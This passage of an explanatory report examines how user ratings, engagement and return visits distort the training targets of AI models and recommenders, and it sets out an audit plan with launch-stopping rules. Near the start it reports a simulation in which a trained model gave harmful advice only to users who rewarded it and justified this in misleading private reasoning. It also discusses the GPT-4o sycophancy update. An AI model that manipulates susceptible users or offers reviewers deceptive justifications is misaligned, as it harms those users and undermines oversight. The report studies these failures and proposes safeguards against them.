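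The researchers also let one trained model write out private reasoning before it answered, in which it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, but a reviewer who relied on it would have found a well-meaning explanation for bad advice.

These results apply to real products only to the extent that the simulation was realistic. The simulated users rewarded some harmful answers by design, and the researchers call the test with undecided users unrealistic. Real developers also combine user ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did, and the other rewards may outweigh the incentive to manipulate.

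The researchers' main reply is that the mechanism needs only a small minority of users to rate in this way, and that some have reason to. People like to be agreed with, they often rate before the consequences appear, and they cannot see everything an assistant does on their behalf. A few may deliberately reward harmful behaviour. The first three reasons are fairly convincing, since in the Claude data, real users approved of conversations with similar problems.

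Low rating rates don't reduce a small group's share of the ratings, so they may not prevent a model from learning about that group. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations, 2% of them with susceptible users, and all users rate 1% of their conversations. The developer gets 10,000 ratings, of which 200, or 2%, come from susceptible users. If those users rate three times as often as others because they are more attached to the assistant, they supply 600 of 10,400 ratings, or nearly 6%.

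Williams and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with real users, because training a model on people who might take its advice would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point to work by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, which found similar effects with human participants when a model was rewarded in training for the approval of paid annotators. The stakes in that study were lower, and annotators may also be harder to manipulate, since a model usually has no information about them, whereas an ordinary conversation reveals a lot about the user.

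The GPT-4o update came closer to a test on real users, and it fits the milder part of the prediction, that rewarding approval can make an assistant more sycophantic. OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to single out susceptible people, and the evidence for such targeting still comes from simulations. Ordinary sycophancy tests would probably not show whether it happens with real users, since they failed to detect it in the simulations.

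### When ratings and results disagree

A more direct way to test a rating is to give people different versions of an assistant, ask what they think of it and measure what they achieve. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind with 297 American workers. Each used an AI system to help write two professional briefs, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working for a large client.

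For the first brief, the researchers randomly gave about half of the workers a planning aid. When a worker typed a request, the aid asked what her message was, who her reader was and what she wanted the reader to do. It then suggested ways to divide the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. The other workers had an ordinary chat window next to their document. Nobody had the planning aid for the second brief.

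| Outcome | Workers given the planning aid, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Quality of the first brief (1–4) | 0.09 higher |
| Quality of the second brief, written without the aid (1–4) | 0.07 higher |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1–5) | 0.34 lower |
| Feeling of control (1–5) | 0.25 lower |
| Workload on the first brief (1–10) | 0.75 higher |
| Time spent on the first brief | 28 minutes instead of 16 |
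| Time spent on the second brief | About 11 minutes in both groups |

The workers with the planning aid wrote better briefs but rated the AI less helpful. A company choosing between the two versions by these ratings would have dropped the one that produced better work. The improvement was a modest 0.29 standard deviations, which would move an average brief from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

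A language model graded the briefs, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. The humans rated a sample of 107 briefs and found a larger advantage of 0.44 for the first brief. However, they saw the original formatting, while the model saw plain text, and workers who had used the planning aid tended to include more headings. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but both sets of grades point in the same direction.

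The low ratings may have been justified. The planning aid added about 12 minutes and some frustration but improved quality only slightly, and a worker may reasonably call a tool unhelpful if the improvement isn't worth the extra time to her. On this reading, the ratings reflected benefit minus effort, while the graders measured only benefit. Also, no worker saw both versions, so none could know that the planning aid had improved her brief.

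Other benefits came later, so the ratings workers gave straight after the first brief could not have reflected them. Those who had used the planning aid wrote clearer instructions to the AI for the second brief, without spending longer on it. In a follow-up survey three days later, 65% of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Only 159 people answered the survey, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

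Kewenig and colleagues cite similar mismatches in other settings. In one experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. Students in classes that required active work learned more but felt they had learned less. Effort seems to lower people's opinion of a tool or lesson even when the effort helps them.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), a study of wellbeing, found that the opposite can happen too. In the study, 401 people spent at least 15 minutes writing about things they were grateful for, an exercise that earlier research had found to have small benefits. Some participants got suggested wording, which they could accept by pressing a key. Others got questions to think about, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby, and could rate each one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Everyone answered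 questions about their wellbeing before and after writing.

The table shows how two common signals correlated with people's opinion of the tool and with changes in their wellbeing. The acceptance rate is the share of suggested wording that a person accepted, and the like rate is the share of their ratings that were positive.

| Outcome | Acceptance rate (199 people) | Like rate (110 people) |
|---|---|---|
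| Opinion of the tool | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Feeling that the text was her own work | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Change in life satisfaction | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Change in balance of good and bad feelings | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Change in gratitude | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Change in feeling moved or uplifted | 0.03 | −0.09 |

Both signals correlated significantly with people's opinion of the tool, but not with any change in wellbeing. People who accepted more of the suggested wording felt less ownership of the text, which may matter in an exercise meant to help them express their feelings.

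With 199 people, the correlation of 0.14 between acceptance and life satisfaction is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.27, so there may be a modest link that the study was too small to confirm. The like rate had little chance of predicting anything because about 86% of ratings were positive, which left little difference between people's rates. The single short session also left little time for wellbeing to change.

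The study also contains a result in favour of ratings. People who got suggested wording rated the tool higher than people who got questions, and their positive feelings increased more. A company choosing between the two versions by ratings would have picked the one that improved people's immediate mood more. Gains in life satisfaction did not differ between the versions. Because everyone had some AI help, the study cannot show whether either version was better than writing alone.

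The correlations in this study compare people who used the same version, and they show whether users who click more also benefit more. An A/B test compares versions, so ratings only have to be higher for the version that helps people more on average. Ratings can therefore be poor evidence about individuals and still identify the better version, as they did here for mood. In the test of the planning aid, however, ratings favored the version that led to lower-quality work. A plausible reason is that suggested wording made the task both easier and more pleasant, while the planning aid improved the work by making people do more of it. Developers should be most suspicious of ratings when one version requires more effort from the user.

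### Heavy use

Return rates and message counts leave open whether people who use an assistant more are better off. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this from late 2024. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily.

The study randomly assigned people to use text or voice for a month, so it provides good evidence about the average effect of voice over that period. The humanlike voice made no difference to people's emotional state, although the researchers had expected that it might.

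The study's more widely reported finding is that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The researchers did not randomize how much each person used it, so this is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, perhaps by taking time from friends. Lonely people may also have turned to ChatGPT more, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. The survey of 4,000 users has the same limitation. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomize the amount of use, for example by paying a randomly chosen group to cut down, as the experiments on social media did.

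Even as a correlation, the finding weakens the case for treating use as evidence of benefit. If heavier use meant greater benefit and nothing else affected welfare, the heaviest users should have been doing best. The most favourable explanation is that they were already struggling and ChatGPT helped them somewhat, but then their use reflects need at least as much as satisfaction.

How a company counts use also matters. Suppose nine people each send 10 messages a day and a tenth sends 90, half the total. If the tenth person sends 20% more, the total rises by 10%, the same as if all nine others send 20% more. A team trying to increase total messages can therefore gain as much from holding its heaviest user's attention as from serving everyone else better. Counting daily users, as OpenAI's October goal did, gives each person the same weight, but it doesn't distinguish someone who returns out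 of loneliness from someone who returns because yesterday's answer was right.

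## Choosing better targets and safeguards

A company that stops ranking by clicks or time spent still needs a target, and whatever it chooses will be another proxy for what users want. YouTube has changed its target several times and explained why.

### YouTube's changes of target

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same ones. It later personalized its recommendations and aimed for clicks, but by 2011 its engineers had realized that a click did not mean anyone had watched the video. In YouTube's own example, a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match keeps opening videos that look like match footage but show people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

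In 2012 YouTube added watch time as a ranking signal. Views immediately fell by 20%, so a team judged by views would have reversed the change. But YouTube later reported that more people kept using the site in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

Watch time had its own weakness because it included time that viewers didn't consider well spent. The engineer who wrote YouTube's account recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. So the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* reports that YouTube sends out millions of surveys a month.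 Most views still have no rating, so a model predicts the rating each viewer would have given.

Satisfaction was not enough either, because some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, YouTube uses human evaluators, who judge a video's accuracy and its speaker's reputation. A second model extends their judgements to the rest of the site, and these judgements can override the other signals.

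YouTube added each new measure to the older ones instead of replacing them. Its *Recommendations*, as it stood in June 2026, lists viewing behaviour, likes, satisfaction surveys and channel quality. The company explains why it added each signal but does not give the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how far surveys have replaced watch time.

### Predicting survey answers for everyone

A paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven already used surveys about single posts or videos in their ranking. These surveys go to randomly chosen users, whereas most clicks come from a small group of very active users.

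The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can't show whether Ana will like a particular video, but they can still improve a ranking. If scores follow a normal distribution, the predictions for the top 10% of videos average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Those videos' actual ratings will average about 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, which would put a typical one at the 64th percentile.

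Low response is a more serious problem. YouTube checks its model's predictions against survey answers withheld from training, but those answers all came from people who were willing to respond. If teenagers ignore the surveys, the model will estimate their satisfaction from older viewers' answers, and the check will not reveal the mistake.

The wording of a survey matters as well. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale. If 85% of ratings are that high, counting only videos rated four or five stars excludes few of them. YouTube has tried scales with mostly favourable options, up to "absolutely outstanding", which separate good videos from excellent ones. Arab News describes a version of YouTube's recommender that looks for videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently.

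Even with a better scale, valued watchtime is still measured in minutes, so a two-hour video rated four stars adds twelve times as much as a ten-minute video rated five.

Companies can also choose a question because it gives the answer they want. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms have tested different wordings to find ones whose answers agree with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way may be reasonable for demoting misinformation, but the answers are weaker evidence of what users independently want.

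### The short-term cost of quality

A quality score rates an item the same way for every viewer, for example as informative, clickbait or spam. Many workshop participants reported that posts with high predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores, especially in politics and health. Giving quality more weight therefore usually reduces engagement somewhat at first, but participants generally believed that many quality measures make up for this loss by keeping people on the platform longer.

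Two of the public examples that Cunningham and colleagues cite show the reversal.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality rules for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |

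Platforms typically run launch tests for one or two weeks. If these early results had appeared by then, the test would have favoured the wrong version in both cases.

These are only two examples, and they became public through leaked documents, journalism and a company's account of its own success. Changes that permanently reduced engagement may have attracted less attention. Several platforms reported a link between predicted answers to surveys about single items and long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for it. The participants also agreed that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people on a platform than chronological order. They were therefore recommending quality scores and surveys as additions to engagement.

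Quality scores also have a flaw, because the rater doesn't know the viewer. A medical lecture may deserve a top score and still be useless to someone deciding whether to call a doctor tonight. Judging speakers by reputation can also hold back a newcomer who is right. One partial alternative is to promote posts that get engagement from people who usually disagree with each other. An internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to have much higher quality.

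### Return visits as evidence of lasting value

Retention is an attractive target because a user who comes back has made a new decision, whereas someone watching a fortieth video may just not have stopped. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) tried to use the timing of return visits to separate value from impulse. They assumed that both can bring a person back, but the effect of impulse fades sooner.

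In their model, the rate at which a user visits at any moment is

rate = μ + sum over past visits of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is her usual rate, and s is the time since each past visit. The first term in the brackets is the effect of impulse, and the second is the effect of value. On average, a visit directly leads to α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through value. The β terms set how quickly each effect fades, and β₁ is larger than β₂ because impulse fades faster.

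The table shows how many extra visits per day one visit produces. It uses the researchers' simulation values of 4 for β₁ and 1 for β₂, with both α terms set to 0.25 and time measured in days.

| Time since the visit | From impulse | From value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 12 hours | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1 day | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 2 days | Less than 0.001 | 0.03 |

Impulse dominates for the first few hours, but almost all the effect on the second day comes from value. The method compares what a user saw with when she returned to estimate which kinds of content have the lasting effect, and the recommender can then favour them.

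Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible under their assumptions. In simulations, their recommender achieved the highest possible value for the user. A recommender that ranked by value and impulse combined achieved just under half that value, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, though, and the method needs a lot of data. One test used more than a million visits by a single simulated user, which would take a real person about 560 years at five visits a day. A company could pool data from similar people, but it would have to know which people were similar. The proof also requires that the content of a visit does not depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits. Many recommenders break this condition because they learn from past visits.

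The hardest cases are users who return out of dependence. If the pull of impulse fades as slowly as the pull of value, the method can't tell them apart. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addictive use out of their model, but the habits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment lasted for weeks. So although return visits are better than minutes of use at detecting clickbait, they may be no better at detecting a habit the user would like to break. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against simply maximizing the number of daily users, because content that triggers enough impulse could bring people back each day.

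### Anchoring many signals to one

A company can also choose one signal it trusts and use it to interpret the others. Milli and colleagues call this signal an anchor. They used the "See less often" button as the anchor for Twitter notifications, assuming that users never press it on notifications they value.

Suppose users value half of all notifications, the researchers' starting assumption. They reply to 4% of notifications overall, but to only 1% of those on which they press the button. If replying and pressing are otherwise unrelated, 1% is the reply rate for all notifications they don't value. The overall rate of 4% is the average of the two halves, so the rate for valued notifications must be 7%. Seven of every eight replies are then to valued notifications, so a reply raises the probability that the user values the notification from 50% to 87.5%.

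The same arithmetic fails for clicks because people often open a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often". If they open 20% of all notifications but 45% of those they reject, the calculation gives an opening rate of −5% for the ones they value, which is impossible. The researchers fixed this by letting the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had opened the notification.

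The table compares three versions of the model. Each figure is the estimated probability that the user values a notification, given the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Behaviours treated as unrelated | Most links included | Link from opening to the button added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Stay for more than 6 seconds | 0 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

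All three versions use the same data and the same anchor. In the first two, most of these behaviours count as evidence against value. Milli and colleagues preferred the third because its results matched what they expected, for example that a click should raise the probability of value. Comparing results with expectations is useful for catching errors, but it can't confirm that the expectations are right. The third version also relies on a rough comparison between notifications that Twitter sent at random, which the researchers assumed had no value, and ones its algorithm chose.

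The figure for replies is hard to reconcile with the later survey by Epstein and colleagues, in which the posts people replied to had almost no relation to their values. The two studies measured different things, but the anchor may explain part of the conflict. Someone who enjoys arguing, or can't resist it, may reply angrily without asking to see fewer such posts, and the model will then treat her angry reply as a sign that she values the post.

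A positive anchor has similar problems. Milli and colleagues decided against using likes as one because people also like a tweet to bookmark it or end a conversation. They recommend further checks, such as asking users why they acted, comparing the estimates with surveys, and tracking whether more people complain or leave once a recommender uses those estimates.

### Regret, stated aims and controls

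Questions about regret work best after the user has had time to see the result. Some platforms ask about the last visit at the start of the next one, which is convenient but misses anyone who doesn't come back. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users regret a visit. If half of them stay away, compared with 10% of the others, the platform can ask only 100 people with regrets and 720 without. It would measure regret at 12% when the true figure is 20%. Emailing a random sample of users would avoid this particular gap.

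The question should also be narrow. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change and found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Platforms have had more success reducing specific bad experiences, such as teenagers receiving unwanted contact from strangers.

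A platform can instead ask people what they would like their feeds to contain, but they may not act on their answers. Suppose Ana asks for more articles about pensions and then scrolls past them to the cookery videos. This may be the conflict between two selves that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, or her request may not have been sincere. The Twitter audit's simulated feed left this question open. A company could apply Ana's request for a month and then ask whether she wants to keep it. If she does, that is much better evidence than her original request, because she has seen how it changes her feed.

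Controls let people make such requests at any time. YouTube lets viewers choose topics, remove recommendations and delete videos from their history. But on most platforms, only a few percent of users use any ranking control apart from the follow button. Defaults strongly affect the rest. When like counts were visible by default, 0.72% of people chose to hide them, according to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. As with the savings plans that enrolled workers automatically, neither figure measures what people prefer.

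A control that people rarely use can still provide a useful signal. Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it added predictions based on light negative feedback, such as closing a post, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. The main danger is that people also report or block posts to harm someone they dislike, so some platforms limit how much these signals can count.

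### What developers of assistants say they optimize

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when it used feedback. That August, it wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In January 2026, while preparing to test advertising, OpenAI said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

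The August post names another measure, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which can conflict with the first aim. Someone who finishes her tax return and doesn't need help again for three months has done what she came for, but she lowers the monthly figure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the company had an internal goal of 5% more daily users. That goal gives the company a reason to value frequent use for its own sake, though it doesn't break the promise about time, since a daily user may stay for only a minute.

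Outsiders would need internal records to check these commitments, because the 2025 posts do not give OpenAI's reward weights or any measured change in long-term satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries' interviews are useful independent evidence about the company's goals, but they do not establish what later models were rewarded for in training. Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that the promise about time will be harder to keep than OpenAI's promises about advertising and data. Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has a similar concern about commercial incentives. Both are reasons to ask for evidence, but neither shows that OpenAI has broken its promise.

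Developers of more specialized products can set targets that are easier to verify. For example, Cursor's 2026 account of its programming model reports whether edits stayed in the code. Customers can measure this themselves, although edits can stay in the code and still contain mistakes. Personal advice has no equivalent record, so a planned audit is more important there.

### Auditing a new reward for an assistant

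Suppose a company wants to reward its assistant when users come back within a week. The company would use a model to predict from each conversation how likely the user is to return, then add that prediction to its existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The team first defines the outcome that return visits are supposed to indicate. It counts an outcome as good if, two weeks later, the user reports that the answer did what she needed and that she is glad she used it. For factual requests, an expert must also find no serious error. The team then checks existing conversations to see whether return visits correlate with good outcomes.

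| Type of conversation | Good outcomes among users who returned | Good outcomes among users who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80% | 70% |
| Letters and documents | 74% | 72% |
| Personal advice | 55% | 65% |

Among people who ask for personal advice, those who return are doing worse, perhaps because people in difficulty keep coming back. This removes the reason to reward returns for personal advice, though it doesn't prove that doing so would harm users. The team excludes personal advice from the new reward but still has to test it, because a way of responding that the assistant learns in one subject can spread to others.

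The two-week question will miss people who don't answer. Suppose the team asks 4,000 users and 1,600 reply, 75% of them with good outcomes. It then picks 300 of the 2,400 non-responders at random, telephones them and offers a small payment. Of these, 210 answer, and 60% report good outcomes. Combining the groups gives

0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 60% = 66%

This assumes that the 90 people who still didn't answer resemble the 210 who did. The figure would be 55% if all 90 had bad outcomes and 73% if all had good ones. Without the telephone calls, the range would have been 30% to 90%. The calls narrow it this much because the team chose those 300 people at random.

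The team should next check for harm to the most vulnerable users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that what looks like a 1% change for everyone may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. The team should begin with simulated users and conversations written by clinicians, because it would be wrong to expose real people to an untested version to look for harm. Reviewers can give the assistant pairs of nearly identical requests, one from someone who seems isolated and one from someone with close friends, and compare the advice. Williams and colleagues' model failed this kind of test when it gave harmful advice only to the users who rewarded it.

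If that stage goes well, the team can include vulnerable volunteers in the live test. It has to recruit them separately, because a general sample contains too few. If they make up 2% of users, 6,300 replies for each version would include only 126 from this group, and the margin of error when comparing versions would be about 12 percentage points. With 1,100 replies from the group for each version, the margin falls to about 4 points.

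The company should set the cap on the reward's weight according to the errors it most wants to avoid. Suppose a serious factual error lowers an answer's helpfulness score by 0.30, and the predicted chance that the user returns differs by at most 0.5 between two answers. With a weight of 0.2, the new reward can favour one answer by no more than 0.10, which is too little to make up for the error. With a weight of 0.6, it can favour one by as much as 0.30, which is enough to cancel the error out. The cap should apply to all the rewards for user approval combined, because small changes can add up, as OpenAI believes they did in the GPT-4o update. Even a low cap leaves some risk, because when two answers are equally helpful, the smallest weight is enough to favour the one that makes the user more dependent.

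The live test should run for much longer than two weeks. Platforms often keep a comparison group, called a holdout, for six to twelve months. The team trains two versions of the assistant that differ only in the new reward and gives both the same later updates. Otherwise, it could mistake another improvement's effect for the reward's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the team needs about 6,300 replies for each version. At a response rate of 40%, that means asking about 15,700 people in each group. A few telephone calls to people in both groups who didn't reply can show whether the new reward has changed who replies.

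Before the test begins, the team writes down which results would stop the launch. The last column gives the results after six months.

| Measure | Result that stops the launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes, all users | The data do not rule out a fall of more than 2 points | Down 0.8 points, give or take 1.7 |
| Good outcomes, vulnerable volunteers | The data do not rule out a fall of more than 5 points | No change, give or take 4 |
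| Paired requests | Reviewers find more harmful advice than from the old version | No difference |
| Users who return within a week | None, because this is the signal under test | Up 3% |

The launch stops because good outcomes may have fallen by as much as 2.5 points, more than the team had agreed to risk. The team can collect more replies if the original plan allowed for that, or drop the reward. Without a written rule, the team could have described the same result as no significant change in outcomes and a welcome rise in return visits.

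The team needs a separate rule for serious harm that lets reviewers halt the test at any time instead of waiting six months, even if they can't yet measure the problem precisely. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. The person who applies the rule should not have a usage target. An outside auditor should receive a dated copy of the rule before the test starts, so that the company can't change it unnoticed after seeing the results.
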